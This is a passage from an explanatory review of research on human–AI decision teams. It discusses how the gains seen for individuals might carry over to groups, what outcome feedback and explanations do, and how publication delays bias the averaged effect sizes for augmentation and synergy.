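This criticism leaves the two syntheses largely intact. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that people were more accurate with an AI than without one, regardless of what the participants knew. But the criticism weakens the explanation that combinations fall short because people are biased for or against AI, since some of the shortfall may instead come from experiments that gave people no way to do better. Outcome feedback can supply part of the missing information, though only slowly.

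### From one person to a group

Both syntheses mostly describe one person working with one AI, and the unit of analysis in the 2024 paper was the individual. The same arithmetic of disagreements applies to a group choosing between its own answer and an AI's, but groups tend to start out more accurate than their average member.

Suppose a team is right 80% of the time without help, compared with 70% for one person. It consults the same 90% accurate AI and also picks the right side in 70% of disagreements. The AI then adds about 10 points to the team's accuracy, compared with 17 for the individual, but the team ends up very slightly ahead of the AI, while the individual ends up 3 points behind it. On this reasoning, groups should show less augmentation than individuals but have a better chance of synergy. *The Cybernetic Teammate* found that AI helped individuals more than pairs, which fits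 the first prediction, but its results don't show whether groups have a better chance of synergy.

The prediction also assumes that groups judge disagreements as well as individuals do. The experiments on reoffending and logic puzzles suggested that this may depend on the task. Discussion could also make members more or less likely to double-count evidence they share with the AI.

Even the effect sizes do not transfer directly from individuals to groups, because groups' scores usually vary less. If teams of four averaged their members' independent scores, the standard deviation would be half as large, and the same gain in points would produce an effect size (g) twice as large.

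The finding about feedback may matter more for groups than the averages do. In the thirty-team experiment, teams learned the correct answer after every question, which most studies in the 2024 synthesis did not allow. But their agents gave no explanations, and in Berger and colleagues' analysis, feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Players in the quiz tournaments had both feedback and explanations, and they seldom over-relied on their agents. No experiment has yet randomly assigned groups to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither.

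### How old the evidence is

The 2024 synthesis covered papers only through June 2023, before most experiments with modern language models had appeared. *AutoAnalysis* is much more recent, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review can take years. For example, an experiment on management consultants using AI circulated as a working paper in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. The models that screened and read the papers are therefore much newer than most of the models the participants used.

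This delay probably biases the two averages in opposite directions. A stronger AI can improve people's decisions more, so the average of 0.53 may understate how much current models could help people who use them well. Synergy is probably harder to achieve with current models than the average of −0.35 suggests, at least on decisions where people have no information of their own to add.
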